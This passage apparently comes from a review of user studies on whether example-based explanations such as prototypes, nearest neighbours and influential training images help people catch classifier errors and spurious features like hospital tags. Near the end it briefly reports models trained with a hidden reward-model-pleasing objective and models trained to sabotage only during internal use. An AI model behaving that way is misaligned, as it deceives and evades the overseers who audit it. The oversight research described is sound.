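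ProtoPNet: z(0.732) − z(0.536) = 0.619 − 0.090 ≈ 0.53

ProtoTree: z(0.660) − z(0.628) = 0.412 − 0.327 ≈ 0.09

| Explanation (birds) | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |
| BagNet heatmap | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |

These values are low. If half the predictions were wrong, a person with no bias toward either answer would judge about 60 per cent of cases correctly with a d′ of 0.53 and 52 per cent with a d′ of 0.09, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The estimates are also imprecise. Participants differed greatly, and with 50 people per study, each d′ for the prototype models has a standard error of a little under 0.2, so the gap between ProtoPNet and ProtoTree could be partly due to chance.

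The last column suggests that people tended to accept whatever kind of explanation they saw, and that this tendency was, if anything, slightly weaker with prototypes than with heatmaps. HIVE therefore gives reason to think that people are too ready to accept examples, but not that they accept them more readily than other explanations.

People seem to have done poorly with ProtoTree because they could not tell whether its matches were good, rather than because decision trees confused them. When tested on a simple tree, people answered 86.5 per cent of the questions correctly. In another version of the agreement task, participants picked the first step in the model's reasoning that they disagreed with. They judged 52.8 per cent of predictions correctly, compared with 53.6 per cent in the original version, and neither figure was significantly better than guessing.

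HIVE's other main task removes the tendency to accept, because participants had to choose one of four candidate answers. With ProtoPNet, they compared four explanations and chose correctly 54.5 per cent of the time. With ProtoTree, they judged the last two branches of the tree themselves, which led to one of four species, and were correct 33.8 per cent of the time. Chance accuracy was 25 per cent.

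ProtoPNet does fairly well on this task, but the researchers tested the prototype models only on photographs that the model had classified correctly. The right answer was therefore also the one the model had scored highest, so a participant who simply looked for the best match was following the model's own rule. An overseer needs help when the best match belongs to the wrong species. Kim and colleagues did test misclassified birds with the two heatmap methods, and participants' accuracy fell from 71.2 to 26.4 per cent with GradCAM and from 45.6 to 32.0 per cent with BagNet. There is no obvious reason why accuracy with prototypes would not fall similarly.

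The lack of a comparison group without explanations matters more than any of this. Kim and colleagues explain that, with the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing relevant to go on, so they compared the results with chance. That is a fair way to test whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, but it can't show that explanations caused the high acceptance. People shown only a photograph and told that a computer had classified it might well say "probably correct" 60 per cent of the time, because computers are usually right about such things. "Confirmation bias" is therefore an interpretation of HIVE's results. The agreement task recorded how much people accepted the predictions, and other habits, such as deferring to machines, would produce the same numbers.

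### The same test on newer prototypes

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, tested a newer kind of prototype in much the same way. Unlike ProtoPNet, EPIC adds prototypes to an already trained image classifier without changing its outputs. It recombines the channels of the network's last layer, each of which responds to some visual pattern, so that they overlap less. For each channel, it then shows the five training images that activate that channel most. The explanation for a prediction consists of the channels that contributed most to it.

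Sixty people per dataset saw a photograph with an EPIC explanation and said whether they thought the model was correct. On everyday objects from ImageNet, they accepted 63.7 per cent of correct predictions and 55.3 per cent of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.22. On birds, they accepted 61.1 per cent of correct predictions and 70.6 per cent of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of about −0.26. People found the explanations for wrong bird predictions at least as convincing as those for right ones, as the sceptics would expect if a model errs where the misleading matches are good.

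In a second test, people saw explanations for the network's two most likely classes and had to say which one it had chosen. They were right 56.8 per cent of the time on ImageNet and 55.0 per cent on birds, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Borycki and colleagues emphasise that this is significantly better than chance, but it shows very little insight into the model, given that the explanations contained the patterns that had contributed most to each score. Like HIVE, this study had no group without explanations, so it confirms that errors are hard to spot from prototypes but does not show whether prototypes make them harder to spot.

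### When some people see no examples

The clearest test with a proper comparison group is *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, in which 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, using a reference image for each species. They gave their own answer, saw an image classifier's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The classifier was right on seven of the 12, and the researchers told participants it was about as accurate as an average person. One group saw only the suggestion. Each of the other groups also saw a feature attribution, the two nearest training images, or those two images with the important regions highlighted.

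| Shown with the suggestion | Corrected own mistake when the model was right | Kept own correct answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature attribution | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Neighbours with highlights | 50.4% | 72.7% |

When people saw neighbours, they moved towards the model's answer more than they did with the suggestion alone. They corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their own correct answers. These effects cancelled out, and accuracy rose between first and final answer by 7.3 points with neighbours and 7.2 points with the suggestion alone.

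Counting a corrected mistake as rightly accepting the model, and an abandoned correct answer as wrongly accepting it, puts these figures on the same scale as HIVE's. Without an explanation, d′ is about 0.99 and c is 0.72, meaning people were reluctant to switch. With two neighbours, d′ is about 0.79 and c is 0.42. Participants varied enough that the drop in d′ could easily be chance, but the fall in reluctance is more substantial, which is close to the pattern the sceptics predict.

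The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The significant result for wrong suggestions comes from comparing the two groups that saw examples, combined, with the group that saw none. The loss of correct self-reliance could be anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points, which is to say trivial or very large. The researchers chose their comparisons after seeing the data, and describe the work as exploratory. They also gave a score of 50 per cent to any participant who had no chance to show a given kind of reliance, which makes the averages less informative.

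These neighbours may have done harm, when those of Chen and colleagues did not, because participants saw the neighbouring photographs without true labels or the model's predictions for them. The researchers left these out so that the examples would contain no more information than the feature attributions. Participants therefore could not see when the model had also got both neighbours wrong, which was the most useful warning in Chen and colleagues' study. They had only the resemblance to go by, and for ten of the 12 photographs both neighbours belonged to the species that the model had suggested.

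In a second part of the study, people had to work out the model's suggestion for new photographs using only the explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the suggested species, people who saw examples did 33.6 points better than people who saw feature attributions, so they could evidently recognise the species in the neighbours. But as the researchers point out, working out what the model predicted is different from knowing why, and it did not make people better at rejecting errors.

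Expertise may protect overseers less than one would hope. The differences between kinds of explanation appeared only among participants who were good at the task on their own. The paper also cites an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than others by wrong advice that came with fitting examples, possibly because experts notice more real similarities and each one looks like a reason to agree.

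Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran a similar but larger experiment on tabular data. In one task, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction before seeing the model's and another afterwards. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of four kinds, including nearest neighbours.

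According to the bird study's summary of these results, feature attributions helped people accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones, but examples did not. A later journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with similar aims. In these, many kinds of explanation failed every test when people knew little about the subject. This is evidence that neighbours did not help, which is a weaker finding than that they made people accept more errors. Chen and colleagues list Wang and Yin among studies suggesting that explanations increase reliance on wrong predictions, but their point is about explanations in general.

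One large experiment provides evidence against this view. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) had 501 people use an image classifier to help them decide whether to pick mushrooms. Nearest neighbours improved their decisions more than GradCAM heatmaps or a display of the concepts the network had detected. According to the bird study's summary, the benefit of examples appeared only when the classifier was wrong, the reverse of what sceptics predict.

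Humer and colleagues also found that the effects of explanations varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. The disagreement is therefore largely about how often a wrong output comes with an example that matches the input poorly. Another study on a single dataset can't settle this, because the answer depends on the classes, the training data and the search method.

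### Do examples make errors look more acceptable?

Ford and colleagues tested a milder version of the sceptical claim, that examples make a wrong output seem less wrong without persuading people that it is right. They used a neural network that reads handwritten digits, a task at which every participant was an expert. In two experiments with 349 people in total, participants rated how strongly they agreed that a classification was correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). One group saw the three nearest training images. The other saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups had the same number of pictures.

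Examples raised the average rating of errors from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. Both increases are statistically significant but small. Examples made no reliable difference to ratings of correct outputs. People who saw the examples still firmly rejected the errors, and they may have had a sensible reason for rating them slightly higher. If the training data contain 0s that look like 6s, a network that reads a 6 as a 0 has made an understandable mistake, and someone might give it a 2 instead of a 1. The ratings can't be used to tell whether people thought an output might be correct or just understood how the error happened.

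*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) says that a journal article by Kenny and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion, that examples made errors seem more correct, though people still recognised them as errors. The article shares authors, a method and a set of digits with the 2020 paper, and the two probably report some of the same experiments, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

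Ordinary handwritten digits are a hard test for the sceptical view, because people recognise them so easily. Ford and Keane also tested digits that are harder to recognise. They showed 96 English speakers classifications of ordinary digits and of digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India, each with three nearest neighbours. Participants identified 77 per cent of the errors on ordinary digits and 43 per cent of those on Kannada digits. The average rating of an error was 2.15 for ordinary digits and 3.15 for Kannada digits, just past the middle of the scale. Yet people rated the explanations of Kannada errors as fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5.

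Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their design can't establish this, since everyone saw examples, and people without them might have found fewer errors or more. The study does show that similar examples fall far short of replacing knowledge of the subject, and that people who miss most of the errors may still call the explanations helpful. In both scripts, participants rated explanations of correct outputs as more helpful than explanations of errors. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the answer was easy to confirm.

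The same researchers later tested examples that were deliberately less close matches. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people 36 classifications of Kannada digits, half of them wrong. One group saw the usual nearest neighbours, and the other saw images typical of the predicted class. The method finds these typical images by taking the median of each pixel over all training images in the class, then picking the images that differ least from this median picture in the regions that matter to the network's prediction.

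The typical images were further from the input than the nearest neighbours, and closer to the centre of the class. People who saw typical images gave errors an average rating of 2.49, compared with 2.83 for people who saw nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct outputs hardly differed, at 4.33 and 4.35. People who saw typical images also decided faster, taking about 13 seconds per item instead of 16.

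This is good evidence for one step in the sceptics' argument. Both groups saw examples from the same class, so the advantage must come from the choice of examples. The most likely explanation is that close matches hid errors that typical examples revealed. This also suggests that showing what the predicted class normally looks like could remedy the problem.

The remedy has a drawback for anyone who wants to catch wrong reasons. The formula that ranks the typical images compares each candidate with the median picture and does not use the input. The images can therefore show that an input doesn't belong in the predicted class, but they show very little about why the network put it there. In the hand X-ray example, three typical pre-puberty hands beside the hand of a sixteen-year-old would expose the wrong answer, but if the three images happened to have no hospital tag, nothing on the screen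 would point to the tag as the reason for the error.

### Stated trust and behaviour

The studies measured different combinations of attitudes and behaviour:

| Study | Attitudes that people reported | What people did with each case | Group without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Preference for a model with explanations | Accepted or rejected it, or chose among four | No |
| Borycki and colleagues | None beyond confidence in each judgment | Accepted or rejected it, or chose between two | No |
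| *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* | Confidence in their own answers | Decided before and after advice | Yes |
| Wang and Yin | Their sense of understanding the model | Decided before and after advice | Yes |
| Ford and colleagues (2020) | Trust and satisfaction | Rated its correctness | Yes |
| Ford and Keane (2022) | Trust and satisfaction | Rated its correctness | No |
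| Ford and Keane (2025) | Trust and satisfaction | Rated its correctness | No |

Only the 2020 experiments compared stated trust with and without examples, and they found no difference. The survey could detect other influences, since people reported clearly less trust in a network that was wrong on 30 per cent of the items than in one wrong on 3 per cent. In the two later studies, stated trust also stayed about the same across familiar and unfamiliar scripts and across the kinds of neighbours shown, even though people's ability to spot errors changed.

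HIVE's participants said they preferred to have explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. The question was hypothetical and covered heatmaps as well as prototypes, and participants had just spent several minutes with explanations when they answered it. They also slightly overestimated their own understanding, rating it 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 once they had learned their scores.

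The view that similar cases mainly raise trust is therefore more accurate about behaviour than about attitudes. Where examples had an effect, they made people more willing to accept a particular output but barely changed their opinions of the system as a whole. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists before and after it began showing them similar cases might find their trust unchanged and conclude that the examples had done no harm. To test that conclusion, it would have to include some X-rays that the network had misread and count how many of the misreadings the radiologists accepted.

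## Whether the overseer must already suspect the flaw

A third view is that explanations by example can confirm a flaw the overseer already suspects, but rarely reveal one that nobody has thought of. An overseer who sees a tagged hand X-ray beside three tagged neighbours may notice only that the three hands are young, while one who already wonders about hospital tags will notice the tags.

This would explain why the evidence on explanations in general looks contradictory. Adebayo and colleagues observe that researchers have often used explanations to expose spurious features, while participants in user studies tend to struggle with the explanations. The researchers usually knew about or suspected the feature beforehand.

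Testing this view requires one group of participants who know what flaw the model may have and a blinded group who are not told. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 study of image classifiers had both.

### Three planted signals

The researchers planted three signals: the hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a slight blur over the background. They paired each signal with a single class. Anyone can see the tag and the stripes once they look, but the blur is hard to notice even then. Besides the hand X-rays, the study used knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

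The researchers sorted the networks with the test already described for the tag, and called the result the spurious score:

spurious score = P(output is class c once the signal is added | output was some other class before)

The study set thresholds of 0.85 for a spurious network and 0.1 for a normal one, so it compared networks that relied on a signal almost completely with networks that hardly used any of the three. A network that gives a tag moderate weight falls between the thresholds, and its flaw would probably be harder to find than the ones tested.

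The researchers then compared explanations in three ways before involving any participants:

| Measure | Input | Explanations compared | What high similarity means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Has the signal | The flawed network's, with an ideal one that points only to the signal | The method can confirm the flaw |
| Cause for concern | Lacks the signal | The flawed network's, with a sound network's | The reviewer gets no warning |
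| False alarm | Has the signal | The flawed network's, with a sound network's | A sound network looks flawed |

The cause-for-concern measure represents a reviewer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at untagged X-rays.

The similarity score for heatmaps was close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. When the researchers knew about the tag and used tagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps matched the ideal explanation fairly well, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81. For the blur, the scores were only 0.13 to 0.21, so the heatmaps failed to reveal that flaw even when the researchers knew exactly where it was.

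Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps gave no warning on inputs without the tag, but their numbers support this less clearly. On hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods had cause-for-concern scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. The flawed and sound networks therefore produced different heatmaps. But a reviewer normally has no sound network to compare with the flawed one, and a heatmap of an untagged hand cannot highlight the tag.

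The study tested explanations by example using influence functions, measuring the share of top-ranked training images that belonged to the input's true class. When the input carried the signal, this share was higher for flawed networks than for sound ones, so a reviewer who takes examples from the right class as a good sign would think better of the flawed network. The likely reason is that images in that class share the tag. For a hand near the boundary between age groups, a sound network's top-ranked images might come from the neighbouring group, whereas those of a network that relies on the tag can all be tagged images of young children. On inputs without the signal, a statistical test could not distinguish the two kinds of network.

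However, this comparison used only the class labels of the examples. Three tagged "pre-puberty" images would get the same score as three untagged ones, even if a person could see the difference at a glance. The result shows that the labels can be falsely reassuring. The user study addresses whether people notice the tags in the pictures.

### What 200 people recommended

The 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the other. Some participants saw only the predictions. Others also saw heatmaps, influential training images, or concept scores, which measure how strongly an output depends on a feature named in advance, such as floppy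 ears or a tag.

The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from no explanation, as reported in the paper.

| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, blinded | Flawed model, blinded | Sound model, warned | Flawed model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
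| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |

Blinded participants who saw no explanation gave both models a 4. This is unsurprising, since a model that relies on a spurious feature can still perform well.

With influential examples, the median rating fell to 3 for both the flawed model and the sound one. The examples made people more cautious about whichever model they were judging, rather than helping them detect the flaw. A hospital that followed these ratings would be as hesitant about a good network as about the one that reads tags. If the study had tested only flawed models, the drop would have looked like a modest success for examples.

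We would also expect people who could make little sense of the examples to rate everything 3. Outliers can fill the top of an influence ranking, so someone may see a beagle explained by a strange assortment of other dogs and reasonably not commit either way.

Heatmaps and concept scores did slightly better in the blinded group, with the flawed model rated one point below the sound one. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the flawed model one point higher than the sound one, even though nothing on their screens could have revealed the signal. Medians on a five-point scale are also coarse, so a small real difference between the ratings with influential examples could have gone undetected.

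Warned participants did no better with influential examples, with medians still at 3 and 3. This is a problem for the simple form of the third view, because the warning should have helped if examples are good at confirming suspicions. Only concept scores led warned participants to reject the flawed model, with a median of 2. A concept score is labelled with the feature's name, so participants only have to decide whether a good model should use that feature. With examples, they must still find the signal in the pictures and work out that the pictures have it in common. The study thus supports the claim that examples rarely reveal an unsuspected flaw, but not the claim that they confirm a suspected one.

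The paper and its appendix do not report the reasons participants gave for their ratings. Those reasons could have shown whether anyone who gave the flawed model a 3 had seen the signal.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers shows how much participants' reasons can add to their ratings. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. All of them saw heatmaps and rated whether they would recommend the model, then picked a reason from four prepared answers or wrote their own. For a model that relied on the background, the median ratings with the three heatmap methods were 2, 2 and 3, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. With every method, a majority said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some participants still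 recommended the model. For a different model that had learned from wrongly labelled images, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, and people overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as their reason.

People rejected a model that gave wrong answers but were hesitant about one that relied on a wrong reason, even though most of them had noticed the wrong reason. The prepared answers may have helped them notice it, since one option was close to a direct question about whether the heatmap was in the wrong place. Participants who gave a rating of 3 in the 2022 study could also have noticed the flaw and hesitated, or they could have missed it entirely.

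### Confirming a suspicion about text

A study of a text classifier gives better evidence that examples can confirm a suspicion. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a model based on BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Other researchers had already proposed that such models answer "follows" whenever the two sentences share many words. To expose this shortcut, those researchers had built test pairs in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first.

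In one pair from that set, the first sentence is "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the second is "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered that the second follows. A proper reason would involve the relation between passive and active verbs, but the most influential training pairs had nothing to do with that. One paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", and another repeated "Because you're having fun". The two halves of each pair shared words. The model apparently gave the right answer for a wrong reason, and the examples made this visible.

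However, the people who saw it were already looking for it. A reader without the hypothesis might instead have noticed that several of the sentences were short or informal. Han and colleagues also took their test sentences from a set designed to contain the suspected feature, so they did not need to search for an input that would reveal the flaw.

Their numerical test depends on the suspicion even more directly, because somebody must first think to count shared words and negations. For each training pair, they plotted its influence and the share of words its two sentences had in common, then fitted the curve y = ax² + bx + c, where x is influence and y is the share of common words. A large positive a means that the pairs with the strongest influence, for or against the output, tend to share the most words. On the special test sentences, a averaged about 0.0033, whether the model had answered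 "follows" or "does not follow". On 50 ordinary pairs it averaged 0.00065. When the researchers inserted "not" into the second sentence, a fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 for shared words and rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027 for negation. The test can thus track two competing shortcuts within one model.

Han and colleagues warn that the suspected feature's presence in the most influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that the model exploited it. Suppose that 95 per cent of the "pre-puberty" hand X-rays in the training set carry the tag. A network that ignores the tag and supports its output with three images drawn more or less at random from that class will show three tagged images with probability 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. A network that relies on the tag might do so nearly every time. Three tagged images are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the network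 relies on the tag than if it ignores it, which is very weak evidence of reliance. If 30 per cent of the images carry the tag, a network that ignores it will show three tagged images with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so that result is about 37 times as likely if the network relies on the tag.

Examples are therefore least able to confirm the flaw when the tag and the class are most strongly correlated, which is also when a network is most likely to learn the correlation. The overseer would then do better to add or remove the tag and see whether the output changes.

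Han and colleagues ran no user study, and say in closing that they would like to know how people interpret such explanations.

### How many inputs the overseer would have to check

An overseer who doesn't suspect a flaw can find an input that reveals it only by luck. This point is central to the argument about influence rankings in the appendix to Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper. To discover that the model relies on the hospital tag, a reviewer must open a tagged X-ray and then notice that the top-ranked training images also have tags. A reviewer who doesn't know about the tag has no reason to pick that X-ray.

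Suppose that 1 per cent of the inputs carry the signal and the reviewer picks at random. The chance that 20 inputs include at least one with the signal is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the number of inputs n must satisfy 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

| Share of inputs with the signal | Chance of at least one among 20 | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
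| 10% | 88% | about 28 |
| 1% | 18% | about 298 |
| 0.1% | 2% | about 2,994 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that a reviewer who opens the right input will catch the flaw. If the reviewer overlooks the signal half the time, the figure of 298 rises to 598. If the reviewer dismisses one tagged X-ray with tagged neighbours as a coincidence and needs a second to suspect a pattern, it rises to about 473.

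Checking one class at a time doesn't help much either. If there are five classes of equal size and all the tagged X-rays are in one of them, then 5 per cent of that class carries the tag, and checking 59 inputs from it gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the reviewer doesn't know which class to choose, and checking 59 from each of the five takes 295 inputs, about as many as when sampling from all the classes together.

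Three hundred inputs is a plausible number for an audit. The people who judged Kannada digits with nearest neighbours took about 16 seconds per item, so 298 items would take about 80 minutes. X-rays would take longer, and the reviewer would have to stay alert through a very long run of cases with nothing odd in them. The computation was also slow in 2020. Han and colleagues needed about ten minutes on one graphics card to rank 10,000 training examples for a single input, so 298 inputs would take roughly 50 hours.

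In practice people tend to look at far fewer cases and then generalise. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, examined this habit with feature attributions for a text classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. In one review the word "memorable" had an importance of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over the whole test set, words at least as positive as "memorable" scored at least that high only 3.1 per cent of the time, although the natural conclusion from that one review would be that they always do. To be right about 90 per cent of the time, the rule had to allow anything from −0.01 to 1, a range so wide that it is almost uninformative. The paper also tests conclusions drawn from 10 and 30 explanations. It describes 30 as "quite cumbersome" to inspect by hand, and the inspection problem with a 1 per cent signal requires ten times as many.

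Random sampling almost never finds a flaw that appears only in particular circumstances. In 2026 Anthropic trained three language models to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. The models did this during the company's internal use but generally not elsewhere. An auditor who sampled cases from other customers' use would have little chance of finding sabotage, however good the explanations were.

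Examples have one advantage over heatmaps here. Every "pre-puberty" training image in the hand X-ray study carried the tag, so a reviewer shown any of them as an example could notice it even if the input X-ray had no tag. The reviewer might still not find the tag suspicious, because tags in the corner of hospital images are not unusual.

### Whether the explanations contain the information at all

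Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied to Adebayo and colleagues in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the earlier measures are hard to interpret and cannot be compared across kinds of explanation. For example, a similarity of 0.4 between two heatmaps is not on the same scale as the result of a significance test on two lists of training images. They propose judging every method by how accurately one can tell from an explanation whether it came from a flawed network or a sound one.

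The study used a machine-learning model in place of human users. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 flawed and 100 sound image classifiers. They trained the stand-in model to tell flawed classifiers from sound ones using explanations from 70 of each, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The score is the stand-in model's accuracy, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

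Cardozo and colleagues derive this from information theory. If the second model learns as well as possible, its average loss in bits is 1 − D, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they never overlap. In practice the second model rarely learned well enough for this equation to hold, so they reported accuracy instead.

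They tested Integrated Gradients for heatmaps, TracIn for influential training examples, and a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations. TracIn estimates influence from the gradients at several points during training. The classifiers sorted simple computer-generated shapes, flat ones from the dSprites dataset and solid ones from 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image.

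| Dataset and signal | Heatmaps, all images | Influential examples, all images | Influential examples, other classes without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 86.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 82.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 61.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 64.5% |

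Influential examples contain information about the flaw. They worked better than heatmaps on the flat shapes but worse on the solid ones. Extracted concepts usually performed worst.

The most surprising results are in the last column, which covers images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. A reviewer should learn nothing from such images. Cardozo and colleagues had also built artificial "ideal" examples, which showed the signal only when the image belonged to the affected class or carried the signal itself. For unrelated images, these gave an accuracy of 49.6 per cent, no better than guessing. The real examples gave much higher accuracy, so a network's reliance on a stripe must have changed which training images ranked as influential for shapes that had no stripe. The paper gives no firm explanation for this.

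If a person could use this information, the inspection problem would largely disappear, because almost any input would do. But the second model had a great advantage over a person because it was trained on explanations from 140 networks, each labelled "flawed" or "sound". All the flawed ones had the same flaw as the networks in the test, so this was far from a test of detecting an unknown flaw. In some respects the second model had more information than Adebayo and colleagues' warned participants, who had heard about possible signals but had no labelled examples of how those signals change an explanation. A hospital that buys one network has no such examples either, and could create them only for flaws that it had thought of planting.

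The title of Cardozo and colleagues' paper says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The results show that the explanations contain information about these correlations, which Adebayo and colleagues' user study could not have ruled out. This is compatible with the finding that people failed to use the information. Cardozo and colleagues describe it as often imperceptible to human users. That is plausible for the images in the last column, but it remains a guess because their study had no human participants. Someone might well notice a stripe running through all the influential examples for one class.

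### Knowing that something is wrong, but not what

Being blinded and being warned are only two of the possible levels of suspicion. An auditor often has reason to think that a model has some flaw without knowing which. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, even where that is bad for the user. A reward model is the scoring system that stands in for human judgment during training. Four teams then investigated the model for concerning behaviour without knowing its objective.

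The three teams with access to the model and its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. The successful teams found the objective through a small part of the training data that described the supposed preferences of reward models, such as including chocolate in recipes. Training examples can therefore help people find a flaw without being told what it is.

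Unlike a reviewer with three neighbours on a screen, these teams knew they were in an auditing exercise and could search all the data they had with tools of their choice. The incriminating facts also appeared in the data in plain words, whereas a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray comes with no text explaining the flaw. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such explicit text may have made the game unrealistically easy.

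Software can also suggest what flaw to look for. The method in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) collects the images that a classifier gets wrong, writes captions for them, and picks out words that recur. It suggested a link between flowers and the class "ant", and another between caves and the class "wardrobe". An overseer given the word "flower" can then check the ant images and their neighbours for flowers. But the method only uses images that the classifier gets wrong. As long as every tagged X-ray shows a young child, the network's outputs for those X-rays are correct, so the tag would never appear in the captions.

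The AI agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) writes down several hypotheses about what a classifier relies on, runs experiments to test them, and revises its confidence after each result, so it does not have to wait for mistakes. An agent like this could paste a tag onto a sixteen-year-old's X-ray and see whether the output changed, but only if hospital tags were among its hypotheses.

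## Whether many cases side by side reveal more than one case

A model relies on a feature if its outputs tend to change when the feature does. One case can't show this, and a few neighbours of that case usually can't either, because the search picks them for their similarity. If a display shows four tagged hand X-rays, all of young children, the network could be using either the tag or the bones. To tell which, the reviewer needs cases where the tag doesn't match the age, such as a young child's hand without the tag, along with the network's output for each.

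Neighbours explain the model's output for a single input. An overseer can also look at examples chosen to describe the whole model, such as a spread of images sorted by the model's output, or every prototype the model uses. But even a large collection needs to include cases where the right and wrong reasons don't occur together. In the hand X-ray study, the tag and the youngest age group always went together in the training data, so a thousand training images would be no better than three for telling whether the model relied on the tag or the hand.

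### Fifty neighbours of one heartbeat

An explanation can show many neighbours instead of two or three, including those from other classes. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested this with 11 physicians and three medical students. They judged single heartbeats from electrocardiograms, helped by a neural network that sorts beats into normal and three irregular types. The display overlaid the traces of the nearest training beats, ordered 50 of them by similarity, and counted how many belonged to each type. The most common type was the prediction.

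In a second condition, the same people saw the network's prediction, its probability and a feature attribution that highlighted parts of the trace. In a third, they saw the neighbours again and could use an editor to stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and see how the output changed. Each condition had eight correct predictions and four wrong ones.

| Shown with the prediction | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong |
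|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 64% | 73% |
| 50 neighbours | 70% | 48% |
| 50 neighbours and editor | 67% | 50% |

With highlights, people agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than with correct ones. Seven of the 14 participants first leaned towards the right answer, then convinced themselves of the model's wrong one. With neighbours, they often withheld judgement and asked for more information about the patient. The sample is small (56 decisions on wrong predictions per condition), and nobody saw predictions without an explanation. But the 25-point difference is large, and it fits the earlier finding that neighbours do less harm than feature attributions when the model is wrong.

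The participants' remarks suggest that they relied heavily on the neighbours from other classes. One participant doubted a prediction of "normal" because the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, and the beat being classified did not. The neighbours of another type also lacked a P-wave, and that type was the right answer. A display limited to the predicted class would not have shown those neighbours.

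With the editor, participants could test the model's reasons more directly. One physician suspected that the network had called a beat irregular because the beat was narrow, stretched it, and saw the neighbours shift towards normal. But some participants, especially the students, couldn't think of anything to test. The editor also made no visible difference to how often people accepted wrong predictions.

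Participants also learned little about the model as a whole from seeing 50 neighbours. The network was right on 98.3 per cent of test beats but on only 70.5 per cent of one irregular type, which made up 2.7 per cent of the training data. For beats of that type, the search often ran out of good matches and returned odd ones. Participants found these confusing, and it didn't occur to them that the training data might contain too few such beats. They understood at once when the researchers explained it afterwards. They would have learned more about this weakness from a count of training beats by type than from any number of neighbours.

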